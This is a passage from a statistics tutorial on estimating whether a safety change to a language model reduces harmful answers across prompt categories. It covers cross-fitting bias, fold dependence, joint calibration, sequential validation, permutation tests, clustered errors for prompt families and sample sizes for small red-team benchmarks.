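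Suppose the top two categories both have a true effect of 20 points, the others have none, and the algorithm ranks them correctly. In a fold of 60 prompts, the top group has 12 places, but the number of prompts from the top two categories varies. If the fold has only nine, three prompts with no effect fill the remaining places and lower the average. If it has 15, three are left out, which doesn't raise the average. The estimate is therefore about 2 points too low on average. This bias is smaller than the standard error, but Imai and Li prove that such bias can shrink as slowly as the standard error, so adding prompts doesn't make it negligible.

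Using three groups instead of five would move the cutoffs to the middle of categories, where the effect doesn't jump, but each group would then contain an arbitrary part of a category. It is simpler to drop the quantiles and have the rule choose whole categories, such as the two with the largest averages in the other folds. The group is then all the prompts from those categories in the held-out fold, however many there are.

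Imai and Li's theory also requires the algorithm to be stable. As the data grow, the true effect in a group must depend less and less on which training set was used. Ties between categories don't necessarily violate this. In the running example, the choice of category keeps varying between training sets even as the data grow, but the true effect is zero whichever category is chosen.

Categories with different effects cause more trouble in small samples. In the example with one improved category and two folds, the chosen category has a true effect of 20 points 45% of the time and zero otherwise, so its true effect has a standard deviation of about 10 points between training sets, nearly as large as the sampling noise. With 100 training prompts in each category, the rule would choose the improved category about 98% of the time, and the standard deviation would be less than 3 points. The stability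 assumption is therefore reasonable for large evaluations of this kind, but poor for one with 300 prompts.

### Getting back to a named group

A developer usually wants to know which kind of prompt to work on next, and can't learn this from an estimate for "whatever the rule selects". Listing the category chosen in each fold at least shows which categories went into the average. An estimate of 12 points describes the effect on fraud prompts if all five folds chose fraud, but it averages effects across five categories if each fold chose a different one.

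But how often the rule chooses a category is a poor measure of how likely that category is to be the best. With five folds, any two training sets share 180 of their 240 prompts, so their estimates tend to have similar errors. In the running example, the rule chooses the same category from two training sets about half the time, although all ten categories are equally good. Repeating the procedure with many random splits doesn't solve this, because every split uses the same 300 answers from each model. If the developer draws many random halves of the prompts, the category that looks best on all the prompts will come first in about 44% of the halves on average, even when the safety change has no effect.

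The developer could also choose a category using all 300 prompts and report the cross-fitted estimate next to its name, but this is easy to misread. In the example with one improved category, the developer would name the right category about 70% of the time. The true effect is 20 points in that category and zero in any other, but the five-fold cross-fitted estimate is about 12. This estimate indicates roughly how well the rule does on average, so the developer shouldn't present it as the effect on fraud prompts.

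For sorted groups, Chernozhukov and colleagues recommend comparing the average characteristics of the most and least affected groups. A developer might find that fraud prompts make up 40% of the top fifth and 5% of the bottom fifth. Those shares would describe where the algorithm predicts the change will work, but the measured effect would still be an average over the whole top fifth, including the 60% of its prompts that aren't about fraud.

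To measure the effect on a particular category, the developer can use all 300 prompts to choose the category and then collect new prompts from it. If fraud looks best, 60 new fraud prompts would give an unbiased estimate with a standard error of about 7 points, assuming the paired differences vary as much as in the running example.

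## Confidence intervals and tests after cross-fitting

To tell a real effect from noise, the developer needs a standard error for the cross-fitted estimate. A natural approach is to calculate one in each fold and combine them as if the folds were separate experiments. If $s_\ell$ is the standard error in fold $\ell$, this gives

$$\frac{1}{L}\sqrt{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}s_\ell^2}$$

for the average over $L$ folds. When the safety change does nothing, this is too small, because each fold helps to choose what the developer measures on the others.

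### Why the folds are not independent

In the running example with two halves, the two estimates are positively correlated because both tend to be high when the halves yield the same category and slightly low when they yield different ones.

The size of this correlation is easy to calculate for the example. Measure each category's average in units of its standard error, 14.6 points, and let $M = 1.54$ be the expected maximum of ten standard normal draws. One time in ten, the halves choose the same category, and each estimate then averages $M$. Otherwise, each estimate averages $-M/9$, because the ten categories together average zero and the best one has been left out. Once we know which categories the halves chose, the two estimates are independent, so their correlation is

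$$\frac{1}{10}M^2 + \frac{9}{10}\left(\frac{M}{9}\right)^2 = \frac{M^2}{9} \approx 0.26.$$

This correlation raises the standard error of the average from 10.3 points, the figure for independent folds, to 11.6. A test at the 5% level rejects the null hypothesis of no effect when the estimate is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. With the smaller standard error, that cutoff is about 20 points. If there were no effect and the estimate followed a normal distribution, it would pass that cutoff about 8% of the time.

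The estimate doesn't quite follow a normal distribution. The test rejects about 3% of the time when the halves choose different categories and about 63% of the time when they choose the same one, which happens in one case in ten. Together, these give a false alarm rate of about 9%. Most of the false alarms therefore come when the halves agree, which is also when a developer is most likely to believe the result.

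### Why more data does not fix the test

The correlation of 0.26 doesn't depend on the number of prompts. With 30,000 prompts instead of 300, the estimates would be closer to zero, but noise would still determine which category looked best.

He and Yan (2026), in *Non-normal Limits and Joint Calibration of Cross-fitted Heterogeneity Tests*, prove a similar result for methods that rank cases by predicted effect. In their simplest model, the algorithm fits a straight line to one feature, and the test compares the average effects in the top and bottom halves of the ranking. If the treatment works equally well for everyone, the slope of the line is pure noise, but its sign still decides which half counts as the top. In large samples, the test that treats folds as independent then rejects 8.8% of the time with two folds, 11.0% with five and 15.1% with ten.

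Even with the correct standard error, a test can reject at the wrong rate. With two folds, the test statistic's distribution has two peaks, and dividing by its exact standard deviation makes the test reject only 3.7% of the time. With 50 folds, the same correction gives 8.0%. This model meets the stated conditions of Imai and Li's theorem, under which the distribution should be normal, so a normal interval can fail even if their variance formula is exactly right. The problem is worst with few features. He and Yan find that with many features the distribution is close to normal, although the usual standard error is still too small.

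Their solution, *joint calibration*, keeps the estimate and simulates the distribution it would have if there were no effect. For preset categories, the developer would:

1. Estimate the variance of each category's average paired difference in each fold.
2. Draw a random value for every category in every fold, from a normal distribution with that variance and a mean of zero.
3. Apply the selection rule to these values exactly as to the real results, and calculate the cross-fitted estimate divided by its usual standard error.
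4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a few thousand times, and check how extreme the real result is among the simulated ones.

In the running example, this raises the cutoff from 1.96 standard errors to about 2.3, or from 20 points to 24. In He and Yan's simulations with one feature, joint calibration rejected between 4.5% and 5.1% of the time, whether they used two folds or 50. With more than two folds, the distribution becomes lopsided and a single cutoff for both tails can miss most real effects, so they recommend a separate cutoff for each tail.

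They also tried the method on a marketing experiment in which 42,613 customers received either an e-mail or nothing. They tested whether the e-mail's effect on website visits varied with past spending. With two folds, the usual test gave a p-value of 0.035 and joint calibration gave 0.065, so the result was significant at the 5% level only with the usual test. To measure each test's false positive rate, they reassigned the e-mail labels at random 2,000 times. The usual test rejected in 8.8% of these datasets and joint calibration in 4.9%.

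Joint calibration works only when the selection depends on a fixed number of averages, such as one per category. It doesn't cover groups found by a random forest or by a language model that reads the responses.

### Sequential validation

Another approach avoids the problem by never letting a later fold influence what the developer measures on an earlier one. Wager (2024), in *Sequential Validation of Treatment Heterogeneity*, adapts it from earlier work on estimating the value of the best treatment rule. It works with any selection method:

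1. Divide the prompts at random into $L$ equal folds and put them in order.
2. Choose a group using only fold 1, and measure its effect on fold 2. Divide the estimate by its standard error and call the result $T_2$.
3. Choose a group again using folds 1 and 2, and measure it on fold 3 to get $T_3$.
4. Continue until the last fold, each time choosing from all the earlier folds.
5. Combine the results into

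$$T = \frac{1}{\sqrt{L-1}}\sum_{\ell=2}^{L}T_\ell$$

and compare $T$ with a standard normal distribution.

The method works because the noise in a later fold is independent of the earlier folds. Suppose $T_2$ is high by luck. That may change which group the developer measures on fold 3, but if the safety change has no effect, $T_3$ still averages zero whichever group is chosen. The results are therefore uncorrelated, and their sum has the variance the formula assumes. In ordinary cross-fitting, fold 3 also helps choose the group for fold 2, so this argument fails.

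Wager compared three ways of combining folds in simulated trials with 1,000 people, ten features and five folds. A causal forest ranked people by predicted effect, and the test compared the top and bottom halves. *Naive pooling* adds the five test statistics as if they were independent. *Median aggregation* takes the median of the five folds' p-values. The table shows the share of 10,000 simulations in which each method rejected at the 5% level, first when the treatment had no effect and then when its effect depended on one feature (the method's power).

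| Method | False rejections | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Naive pooling | 9.68% | 83.40% |
| Median of five p-values | 0.16% | 21.14% |
| Sequential validation | 5.21% | 65.52% |

Naive pooling has the highest power, but it rejects almost twice as often as it should when there is no effect. The median p-value rejects too rarely. It falls below 0.05 only if at least three of the five folds are significant, which would happen by chance about 0.12% of the time if the folds were independent. Each fold has only 200 people, so even a real effect often fails to reach significance in three of them. Sequential validation can combine five modest results that point the same way.

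Its drawbacks are that the developer never measures anything on the first fold and makes the early choices with little data. This matters more for a small red-team set than for Wager's trials. With 300 prompts and five folds, the first choice in the running example would be based on six prompts per category. The next fold would also have only six prompts in the chosen category, and about 10% of the time all six paired differences would be zero. The usual standard error would then be zero too, and $T_2$ would be undefined. Using three folds, with ten prompts per category in each, would reduce that chance to about 2%.

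### Repeating the split

All of these methods depend on how the prompts happen to fall into folds, so two analysts with the same data can get different answers. The researchers who proposed sorted groups recommend repeating the split many times and reporting medians. In *Reply to*, a response to comments by Wager and by Imai and Li, Chernozhukov, Demirer and colleagues (2025) point out that a median over many splits differs from the median in Wager's table, which uses the five folds of a single split.

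They reran Wager's simulation with one split and again with 100 splits. They tested naive pooling, a sequential method with three folds, and plain sample splitting, which used two-thirds of the data for training and one-third for testing.

| Method | False rejections, one split | Power, one split | False rejections, 100 splits | Power, 100 splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive pooling | 8.40% | 81.01% | 0.81% | 84.25% |
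| Sample splitting | 5.11% | 44.73% | 0.00% | 41.11% |
| Sequential validation | 4.65% | 62.71% | 0.03% | 64.68% |

Repeating the split made false rejections rare for every method, because one lucky split could no longer determine the result. It had little effect on power. Naive pooling with 100 splits had the highest power on this test, and its false rejection rate was well below 5%.

Chernozhukov and colleagues don't expect naive pooling to perform this well in general. Machine learning algorithms usually penalize predictions that are far from zero, so they learn quickly when the true effect is zero for everyone. A more complicated pattern of effects takes longer to learn, and the argument for treating the folds as independent depends on the algorithm learning quickly.

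They do consider naive pooling valid in large samples when the true effect is zero and the algorithm learns this. A later result by He and Yan contradicts that for simple algorithms. Predictions can all approach zero while their order keeps changing, and sorting the cases uses only the order. Their proof covers a single split, and they note that nobody has worked out the distribution of an average over repeated splits. The 0.81% in the table is encouraging, but it comes from one simulation with ten features and a causal forest, so a developer choosing among ten categories shouldn't rely on it.

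Repeated splits also protect against a researcher who tries several random seeds, which determine how the data is divided, and keeps the most favorable result. Chernozhukov and colleagues simulated this with a treatment that had no effect. The simulated researcher estimated the difference between the top and bottom halves with five seeds and kept the largest estimate. The reported difference averaged 0.14 standard deviations of the outcome with Imai and Li's method and a single three-fold split, compared with 0.03 with the median of 100 splits.

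This is the winner's curse again, but the researcher is selecting among seeds instead of categories. For one seed, the standard deviation of the single-split estimate was 0.15. The largest of five independent draws with that standard deviation would average about 0.17, so the researcher gained nearly as much from changing the seed as they would have from collecting new data each time. A developer can prevent this selection by publishing the seed before running the models, but the result would still depend on that one split.

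False rejections remained rare even in this test, rising from 0.40% to 1.66% for the single split. Imai and Li's intervals were therefore too wide here, but He and Yan show that such intervals can be too narrow in simpler settings.

### Fava's central limit theorem

Confidence intervals and tests based on medians over many splits are usually cautious, because they have to allow for unknown dependence between the splits. *Training and Testing with Multiple Splits* (Fava, 2025) instead averages the estimates and works out how the average varies. The target is the average true value for the models the splits produced, so it depends on the data, as does the target of Hubbard and colleagues.

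Fava proves that the error in this average is approximately normal in large samples, as long as the fitted model converges to some limit as the data grow. The limit doesn't have to be correct, and the model can converge to it at any speed, so the theorem can be used with random forests and neural networks, whose convergence rates are hard to establish.

The theorem also gives the cost of each way of splitting. Compared with measuring on all the data, a single split that keeps a share $\pi$ for estimation multiplies the variance by $1/\pi$. Repeating such a split $R$ times and averaging multiplies it by

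$$\frac{1/\pi + R - 1}{R}.$$

A single half-and-half split therefore doubles the variance, while using ten such splits increases it by only 10%. Cross-fitting doesn't increase the variance even when done once, because it uses every prompt for measurement equally often. Repeating it makes the result less dependent on the split but doesn't reduce the large-sample variance further.

Normal intervals can still fail in two situations. The first is when the fitted model tends toward predicting the same value for everyone, so noise determines the groups, as in He and Yan's example. The second is when someone compares two prediction models that perform equally well in the limit. Most of the noise in their scores is shared and cancels, and the theorem doesn't describe the small amount that remains.

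In the running example, the theorem's condition fails when all ten categories have the same effect, because the choice of the best one never settles, however many prompts are used. Even if the change works in only one category, 300 prompts are too few for the choice to settle, so a large-sample result is a poor guide.

Fava's remedy for comparing models first tests whether the new model beats a simple baseline in any of the splits, using a simulated cutoff that accounts for the estimated correlation between splits. If the test detects an improvement, the analyst reports the normal interval, and otherwise widens it to include zero. This protects against claiming an improvement when there is none, but the interval may still exaggerate a very small real improvement unless the analyst uses a stricter version of the test. The paper offers a similar remedy for sorted groups, but it has lower power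 and requires more computation.

### The charitable-giving experiment

Fava tested repeated cross-fitting on an experiment in which a US nonprofit sent previous donors fundraising letters, some of which offered to match donations. Fava used data on 6,419 people who had given within the previous two months to check whether the offer raised donations more in the third with the highest predicted effects than in the third with the lowest.

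Fava's method combined the predictions of up to four algorithms and averaged over 100 repetitions of cross-fitting. The two other methods took medians, one over repeated sample splits and the other over repeated sequential validation, and each used one algorithm drawn at random. With two algorithms and three folds, Fava's method detected a significant difference at the 5% level in about half of the runs. Sequential validation did so in less than 20% of runs, even with ten folds, and the median over sample splits almost never did. With random subsets of 2,000 donors, no method detected a difference consistently.

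These percentages are not power in the usual sense, because every run with all 6,419 donors used the same data and only the splits and algorithms changed. The runs therefore can't show whether the difference is real. Some of the advantage may also come from combining algorithms rather than averaging over splits. Better evidence comes from simulated data with a known difference, where Fava's method had higher power.

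To measure false rejections, Fava shuffled the records of who had received a matching offer, which removed any real effect. With two or three folds, every method rejected less than 5% of the time. With five or ten folds and all the donors, Fava's method rejected slightly more than 5% of the time, though less than 10%. Fava therefore recommends the ordinary normal interval with four algorithms and three folds. This recommendation is based on simulations because the theorem gives no guarantee when there is no difference to find.

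Another of Fava's applications, closer in size to a red-team set, used a survey of 319 households in Accra, Ghana, to predict which would be poor 13 years later. With three folds and many repetitions, the estimated poverty rate was 7.6 percentage points higher in the third of households with the highest predicted risk than in the third with the lowest (95% interval 0.2 to 15.0). A more cautious method based on medians gave 8.3 points on the same data (−5.2 to 20.8). With a few hundred cases, the choice of method can therefore determine whether the interval includes zero.

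### Comparing a model with itself

A developer of language models can check a procedure by running it on a change known to do nothing. The developer collects two batches of answers from the old model, labels one "new", and runs the whole procedure: splitting the data, searching for groups, choosing one and calculating its interval. Every true effect is zero, so an interval that excludes zero is a false alarm.

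The null hypothesis is that both batches come from the same distribution on every prompt. The check tests the procedure, not whether the safety change worked. It can also reveal problems in how the data were collected or scored. If the developer collected the batches a month apart, or scored them with different versions of the judge, the procedure may find a difference unrelated to training. The batches should therefore differ in the same ways as those in the real comparison, for example in when the developer ran them.

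One run is not very informative, because even a correct 5% test should raise a false alarm one time in 20. With 200 runs, the estimated false alarm rate has a standard error of about 1.5 points, just enough to distinguish naive pooling's 9% rate in the running example from the intended 5%. Using new answers for every run would take 120,000 answers. Collecting 20 answers to each prompt and drawing two of them at random for each run would take only 6,000, but because these runs share answers, they give less information than 200 separate ones.

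The check also uses only the old model's noise. If the new model gives far fewer harmful answers, its scores vary less, and the false alarm rate for the real comparison could differ.

### Swapping the model labels

The second check uses the real results from both models and needs no new answers. For each prompt, the developer tosses a coin and, on heads, swaps the old and new models' scores. This reverses the sign of the paired difference:

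$$D_i^{*} = \epsilon_i D_i, \qquad \epsilon_i = 1 \text{ or } -1 \text{ with equal probability}.$$

The developer then repeats the entire procedure on the swapped data, including the search for groups, and records the final estimate divided by its standard error. After 999 rounds of swapping, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of swapped results at least as extreme as the real one}}{1000}.$$

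The null hypothesis is that the safety change has no effect on any prompt, so $\tau_i = 0$ for every prompt. If that is true and the answers are independent, each model was equally likely to produce either score, and the real result comes from one more random arrangement of the labels. The p-value is then valid for any number of prompts and any selection rule. It also accounts for the dependence between folds, since the swapped data go through the same folds and search.

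With one answer from each model, the test is also valid under a weaker hypothesis. Each paired difference is then 1, 0 or −1, so if the average difference is zero, 1 and −1 are equally likely. For prompts drawn independently from a wider population, the average effect therefore only needs to be zero for every combination of the features used in the search. The change could help on some fraud prompts and hurt on others, as long as these effects average to zero. With several answers per prompt, the test is no longer exactly valid under this weaker hypothesis. He and Yan tested a similar method, which reassigns treatments at random, in simulations where individual effects varied but averaged zero. The method still rejected between 4.3% and 5.1% of the time.

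Label swapping tests the null hypothesis that the change had no effect, so a significant result does not show that the change worked better on some categories than on others. The test could reject even if the change lowered the harmful rate by ten points in every category. To test for differences between preset categories, the developer can keep the scores fixed and shuffle the category labels among the prompts. The null hypothesis is then that paired differences follow the same distribution in every category, whatever their average.

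Label swapping takes little compute when an algorithm chooses the groups from harm scores, but much more when a language model searches for groups by reading responses, because that search has to run again in every round. In that case, the developer also has to swap the responses along with their scores, which changes the null hypothesis. If the safety change alters how the model words its refusals but has no effect on harm, the responses are no longer interchangeable, and the p-value may be wrong.

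## Drawing the split when prompts are few, related and unevenly categorised

The calculations so far have mostly treated the prompts as independent and evenly divided among ten categories. In practice, a developer may get 300 prompts by writing 30 requests and rewording each one ten times, or by inserting many requests into the same role-play template. Prompts that share a template, a seed request or an author form a *prompt family*, and their results tend to be related. Categories also vary in size, and some are too small to split.

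### Which prompts to keep together

For the wider-population target, every member of a family has to go into the same fold, whether the family consists of paraphrases, requests in a shared template or one attacker's attempts. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, argues that an expert who makes a hundred attempts, each informed by the last, has run only one trial. A second trial would mean starting again with a different person or random seed.

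Repeated responses to one prompt also belong together. Kaur cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which describes a test with 328 prompts and five responses to each. Four of the prompts drew a response more harmful than a standard refusal, and one of those four disrupted the model in about half of its responses. Counting all 1,640 responses as independent would overstate the evidence, because a prompt that works once is likely to work again. Each prompt should therefore have only one paired difference, however many times the models answer it.

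Families of related prompts can be hard to spot. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, studied GSM-Symbolic, a set of math problems whose templates come from 100 older questions, many of which have easier and harder versions. Qiu first split the templates separately at each difficulty level, but nearly all of the roughly 35 original questions in the smaller part also appeared in the other part in a different version. Splitting by original question fixed this. Qiu's main result stayed the same, but a secondary method that had already worked poorly did slightly worse, so the leak had probably made that method look better than it was.

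Merging benchmarks can also create families of related prompts. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) combined 1,973 prompts from five benchmarks and had 1,946 left after removing duplicates. But exact matching misses prompts that are related but not identical. For example, *HarmBench* (2024) modeled its 200 direct requests partly on AdvBench, an older set of harmful requests that is also among those five.

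Sometimes a prompt belongs to two families, one sharing its request and the other its style. *SORRY-Bench* (2024), a test of whether models refuse unsafe requests, has 440 base instructions and about 8,800 variants that apply 20 styles of wording or formatting to them. Each request appears in all 20 styles, so no split can keep both kinds of family whole. Splitting by request lets the developer estimate the effect on new requests in these 20 styles, but estimating the effect on new styles requires splitting by style.

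### How a divided family brings the bias back

Suppose each category in the running example contains three templates with ten prompts each. In each category, the safety change now lowers the harmful rate by 20 points on half of the templates that attackers might use and raises it by 20 points on the other half, so the average effect across all those templates is still zero.

If the developer splits the prompts within each template, five of each template's prompts go into the selection part and five into the estimation part. The category that looks best in the selection part probably has more than its share of templates on which the change helps, and those same templates are in the estimation part. The held-out estimate for that category therefore averages about 11 points, although the true effect is zero. If the developer instead keeps templates whole, using two from each category for selection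 and one for estimation, the estimate averages zero.

The earlier proof of unbiasedness fails here because it assumes the estimation prompts are fresh draws from the chosen group. If the paired differences have a family component with variance $\sigma_f^2$, and a category has $F$ families of equal size, each divided evenly by the split, then the category's selection and estimation averages have covariance $\sigma_f^2/F$. Honest estimation requires this covariance to be zero. With three templates as the families and effects of plus or minus 20 percentage points, the covariance is $0.04/3 \approx 0.013$, while the selection average has a total variance of about 0.032.

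The 11 points are a real difference for the fixed-set target, because the change works better on the templates in that category. A developer who cares only about those templates can divide them.

### Clustered standard errors

Families also make the ordinary standard error too small. Miller gives a clustered version for paired differences, which can be written as

$$\text{SE}_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{n_G}\sqrt{\sum_{c}\Big(\sum_{i \in c}(D_i - \bar{D}_G)\Big)^2}.$$

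Here $c$ runs over the families in group $G$, and $\bar{D}_G$ is the group's average paired difference. The formula adds up the deviations within each family and then squares each sum, so deviations in the same direction reinforce each other.

Suppose 30 prompts come in ten families of three, and six prompts have a paired difference of 1 while the rest have 0. The estimated effect is 20 points, and the ordinary standard error is about 7. If those six prompts make up two whole families, the clustered standard error is 12.6, and the 95% interval includes zero. On real benchmarks, Miller found clustered standard errors up to three times the ordinary ones. In the simulations in Mandujano Reyes's *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026), the average ratio of clustered to ordinary standard errors ranged from 1.4 to 2.1, depending on cluster size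 and how similar the members of each cluster were.

A rough rule, useful for planning, is that families of $m$ prompts multiply the variance by

$$1 + (m-1)\rho,$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between results in the same family. Kaur calculates that with 25 prompts per family, even a correlation of 0.1 makes the set worth only 29% of its nominal size. Qiu found a much higher correlation, about 0.74, for one model's scores on GSM-Symbolic. The average score on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when they came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from ten.

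The correlation for paired differences should usually be lower, because pairing removes whatever makes a template hard for both models and leaves only differences in how well the safety change works. In the original running example, the true effect is zero on every prompt, so families would do no harm.

The clustered formula needs a reasonable number of families. If a category has only one family, the deviations from the category's average sum to zero, so the standard error is zero. Qiu tested a related method, which resamples whole clusters, on small evaluations. Its 95% intervals contained the true score 85% of the time with ten templates, 53% of the time with tasks from two software repositories, and never with tasks from one.

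Qiu estimates $\rho$ from other data and widens the ordinary interval by a factor of $\sqrt{1+(m-1)\rho}$. This brought coverage to between 93% and 98% for average scores. A developer could estimate $\rho$ from the paired differences for an earlier safety change, assuming the new change's effect varies across families to a similar extent.

### Splitting by response instead of by prompt

A developer interested only in the fixed-set target can choose a category using one set of responses, then measure the safety change's effect on that category using new ones. The developer can use every prompt for both steps and needs new responses only for the chosen category. In the running example, this takes 60 responses, one from each model to each of the 30 prompts. The standard error is 10.3 points, compared with 14.6 when the developer holds out half the prompts. Ten new responses per prompt from each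 model would reduce it to 3.3.

New responses remove the luck in how the models answered, but not in which prompts the developer drew. In Miller's variance formula for the wider-population target, more responses per prompt shrink the response noise but not $\omega^2$, the variance of the true effects across prompts. In the running example $\omega^2$ is zero, so ten responses to one prompt are as informative as one response to each of ten prompts. At the opposite extreme, where each model always gets the same verdict on a given prompt, the variance stays at $\omega^2/n_G$ however many responses per prompt the developer collects.

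Suppose each model always answers a random 20% of prompts harmfully and never answers the others harmfully. One set of results would look just like the running example, with an average gain of 16 points in the best category. New responses to the same prompts would reproduce that gain exactly, because the change does help by 16 points on those 30 prompts, but new prompts from the same category would show no effect on average. If prompts and responses each contributed half of the variance, new responses would remove about half of the 16 points.

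In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) compared many pairs of models on the same questions and found that response noise usually exceeded the noise from drawing questions. For MATH500, a set of math problems, the standard error from drawing questions was typically less than half the standard error from responses. These were all tests of correctness, so harm scores could behave differently.

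The balance also depends on the models' temperature, a setting that controls how random their responses are. On CRUXEval, a coding benchmark, Wang found that response noise dominated at a temperature of 0.8 and question noise at 0.2, while the total stayed about the same. Lowering the temperature may therefore replace noise that the developer can reduce by sampling more responses with noise that they can't reduce that way. Miller advises against lowering it for this reason, and because it changes the behavior under test.

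*Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) used 300 harmful prompts in ten categories of 30, the same layout as the running example. Because its models always output the most likely next word or word fragment, rerunning those prompts should give essentially the same responses. Checking a selected category would therefore require new prompts.

### Balancing the folds

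A random split can divide a category unevenly. With 300 prompts and five folds, any one fold typically contains two to ten prompts from a 30-prompt category. If the prompts are instead split into halves, a category with only four prompts has all of them in the same half about 12% of the time.

The developer can prevent this by balancing the folds by category. Within each category, they shuffle the families, sort them from largest to smallest, and put each one into the fold that has the fewest prompts from that category so far. They place families that span several categories before the others. The assignment doesn't leak results, because it uses only the prompts and their labels. For the same reason, the developer can exclude categories below a minimum size, as long as they set the minimum before looking at any results.

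Using more folds leaves more prompts for choosing a category but fewer for measuring the safety change's effect there each time. The table assumes ten categories of 30 prompts each. The third column is for the earlier example, in which the change eliminates harmful answers in one category. The last column is for a change that does nothing, and gives the chance that every paired difference in the chosen category is zero in a held-out fold.

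| Folds | Prompts per category to choose with / measure on | Chance of choosing the right category | Chance that all differences are zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15 / 15 | 45% | 0.3% |
| 3 | 20 / 10 | 55% | 2% |
| 5 | 24 / 6 | 61% | 10% |
| 10 | 27 / 3 | 65% | 31% |

A fold in which all the differences are zero gives no usable standard error, which is a problem for methods such as sequential validation. Going from five folds to ten triples this risk and improves the choice only slightly, so two or three folds are a sensible default at this size. The number of families also limits the number of folds, since a category with three templates can't appear in more than three.

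### Weighting categories equally or by size

A developer who averages effects over several categories has to decide how much each should count. Weighting categories by size gives every prompt equal influence, so the average depends on how many prompts the benchmark's designers wrote for each category. Weighting categories equally gives one with few prompts as much influence as one with many.

Weighting categories equally makes the estimate of the overall effect less precise when their sizes differ. In the earlier example with ten categories of 4 to 90 prompts each, the standard error is 3.3 points when categories are weighted by size and 4.9 points when they are weighted equally. The four-prompt category accounts for a third of the variance in the equally weighted average.

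The choice can also change the estimate itself. SWE-bench Verified draws its software problems from 12 repositories of very different sizes. In Qiu's study, choosing repositories with equal probability lowered the average score by 3 to 4 points relative to the average over all tasks.

When the folds select categories of different sizes, the developer also has to decide how to weight their estimates. If one fold's estimate uses 18 held-out prompts and another's uses two, a simple average gives the two prompts as much influence as the 18. Pooling all the held-out prompts is more precise but shifts the target toward large categories. Either is valid, but the developer should decide before seeing the results so they can't choose the weights that give the better number. For a release decision, the most relevant weights may be each category's share of the harmful requests the developer expects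 from users.

### Exact tests with very few prompts

With one response from each model, a prompt that gets the same verdict from both says nothing about the direction of the effect. Only changed outcomes matter. If the safety change has no effect, each changed outcome is equally likely to be an improvement or a deterioration, like a coin toss. McNemar's exact test uses this to calculate a p-value. If all $d$ changed outcomes go in the same direction, the two-sided p-value is

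$$p = 2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^d.$$

If all the changed outcomes go in the same direction, five changes give a p-value of 0.0625 and six give 0.031, so a result below 0.05 needs at least six. If one outcome goes the other way, the result needs at least nine changes in total, and if two do, it needs at least 12. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) presents a software library that uses this exact test when fewer than 25 outcomes have changed and an approximation otherwise.

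In the running example, 32% of paired differences are nonzero, so getting six changed outcomes takes about 19 estimation prompts on average. If the safety change had no true effect, those six would rarely all go in the same direction. If it eliminates harmful answers in a category, every changed outcome is an improvement, but outcomes change on only 20% of prompts. With 15 estimation prompts, the test would detect even this complete success only 6% of the time. With 30 prompts, it would detect it 57% of the time, and it would need 39 to detect it 80% of the time.

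A four-prompt category can't produce a p-value below 0.125, even if the old model answered all four prompts harmfully and the new model answered none harmfully. Sampling more responses per prompt doesn't help if the developer treats each prompt as one unit, because four units still have only 16 possible sign combinations. If the prompts come in related families, each family is one unit, and the developer needs at least six families with nonzero totals to get a p-value below 0.05.

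A more deliberate split can preserve some statistical power. Zhang and Gao (2025), in *Powerful randomization tests for subgroup analysis*, note that tests within small subgroups of a clinical trial often miss real effects. They choose which patients to reserve for testing using patients' characteristics and outcomes, but not the treatment each received.

With paired prompts, the developer could check whether each prompt's two verdicts differ without seeing which model gave which, then make sure that at least six changed outcomes went into the estimation part. The test would remain valid because, when the safety change has no effect, each change is equally likely to go in either direction. But reserving changed outcomes for estimation would exaggerate the average paired difference if there were a real effect, so the developer couldn't use those prompts to estimate the effect's size.

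### How many prompts it takes to detect an effect

For larger groups, Miller's sample-size formula gives the number of independent prompts needed to detect an effect of size $\delta$ with 80% power, using a two-sided test at the 5% level:

$$n = (1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\frac{\text{Var}(D_i)}{\delta^2}.$$

With the running example's variance of 0.32, detecting a 10-point effect requires about 250 estimation prompts in the category, and a 20-point effect requires about 63. If only half the prompts are used for estimation, the category needs about 500 and 126 prompts in total. With four estimation prompts, the smallest detectable effect is about 79 points by the same formula, though the formula is hardly reliable with so few prompts.

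The running example may be pessimistic because it assumes that prompts that are hard for one model are no more likely to be hard for the other. Wang found that the variance of a paired difference is often close to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is one model's average score. With a harmful rate of 20%, that is 0.16, half the running example's value, so the required numbers would also halve.

The problem is worse for rarer harms. If each model answers 2% of prompts harmfully, independently of the other, the verdict changes on about 4% of prompts, so it takes about 150 prompts on average to get six changes. Kaur calculates that a set of 400 prompts has a 19% chance of detecting a drop in the harmful rate from 1% to 0.5%. For 80% power, each model would have to answer about 3,700 prompts. Kaur's calculation doesn't pair the models' scores by prompt, but accounting for shared difficulty can't help much when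 almost every score is zero.

Small samples also make the usual confidence intervals unreliable. These intervals rely on the central limit theorem (CLT), which says that averages of many independent results are approximately normal. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, a position paper by Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), argues against using the theorem for evaluations with fewer than a few hundred questions. In its simulations of a single model, nominal 95% intervals contained the true score 92.5% of the time with 100 questions and less often with fewer. Intervals for paired comparisons and clustered data were also too narrow in small samples. Large benchmarks have the same problem when developers report categories separately, because each category is then a small evaluation.

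Bowyer and colleagues recommend Bayesian intervals, which start from a broad range of possible values and narrow it using the data. If all four paired differences in a category are zero, the usual interval has no width. A Bayesian interval runs from −39 to +39 points if it starts by treating every combination of improvement, deterioration and no-change rates as equally likely. Bowyer and colleagues' simulations somewhat favor the Bayesian method because most of them draw the true scores from the distribution that the method assumes. With other distributions, the Bayesian method generally did at least as well as the usual interval.

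### Category sizes in current benchmarks

Developers still use small benchmarks to test safety training. *Safety for Whom?* (2026), which studies how to teach models when to refuse, tests its models on HarmBench, StrongREJECT and other benchmarks. *REACT* (2026), which presents a method for controlling models' reasoning, uses 273 of StrongREJECT's prompts and a 450-prompt set derived from SORRY-Bench. It found two prompts in both sets.

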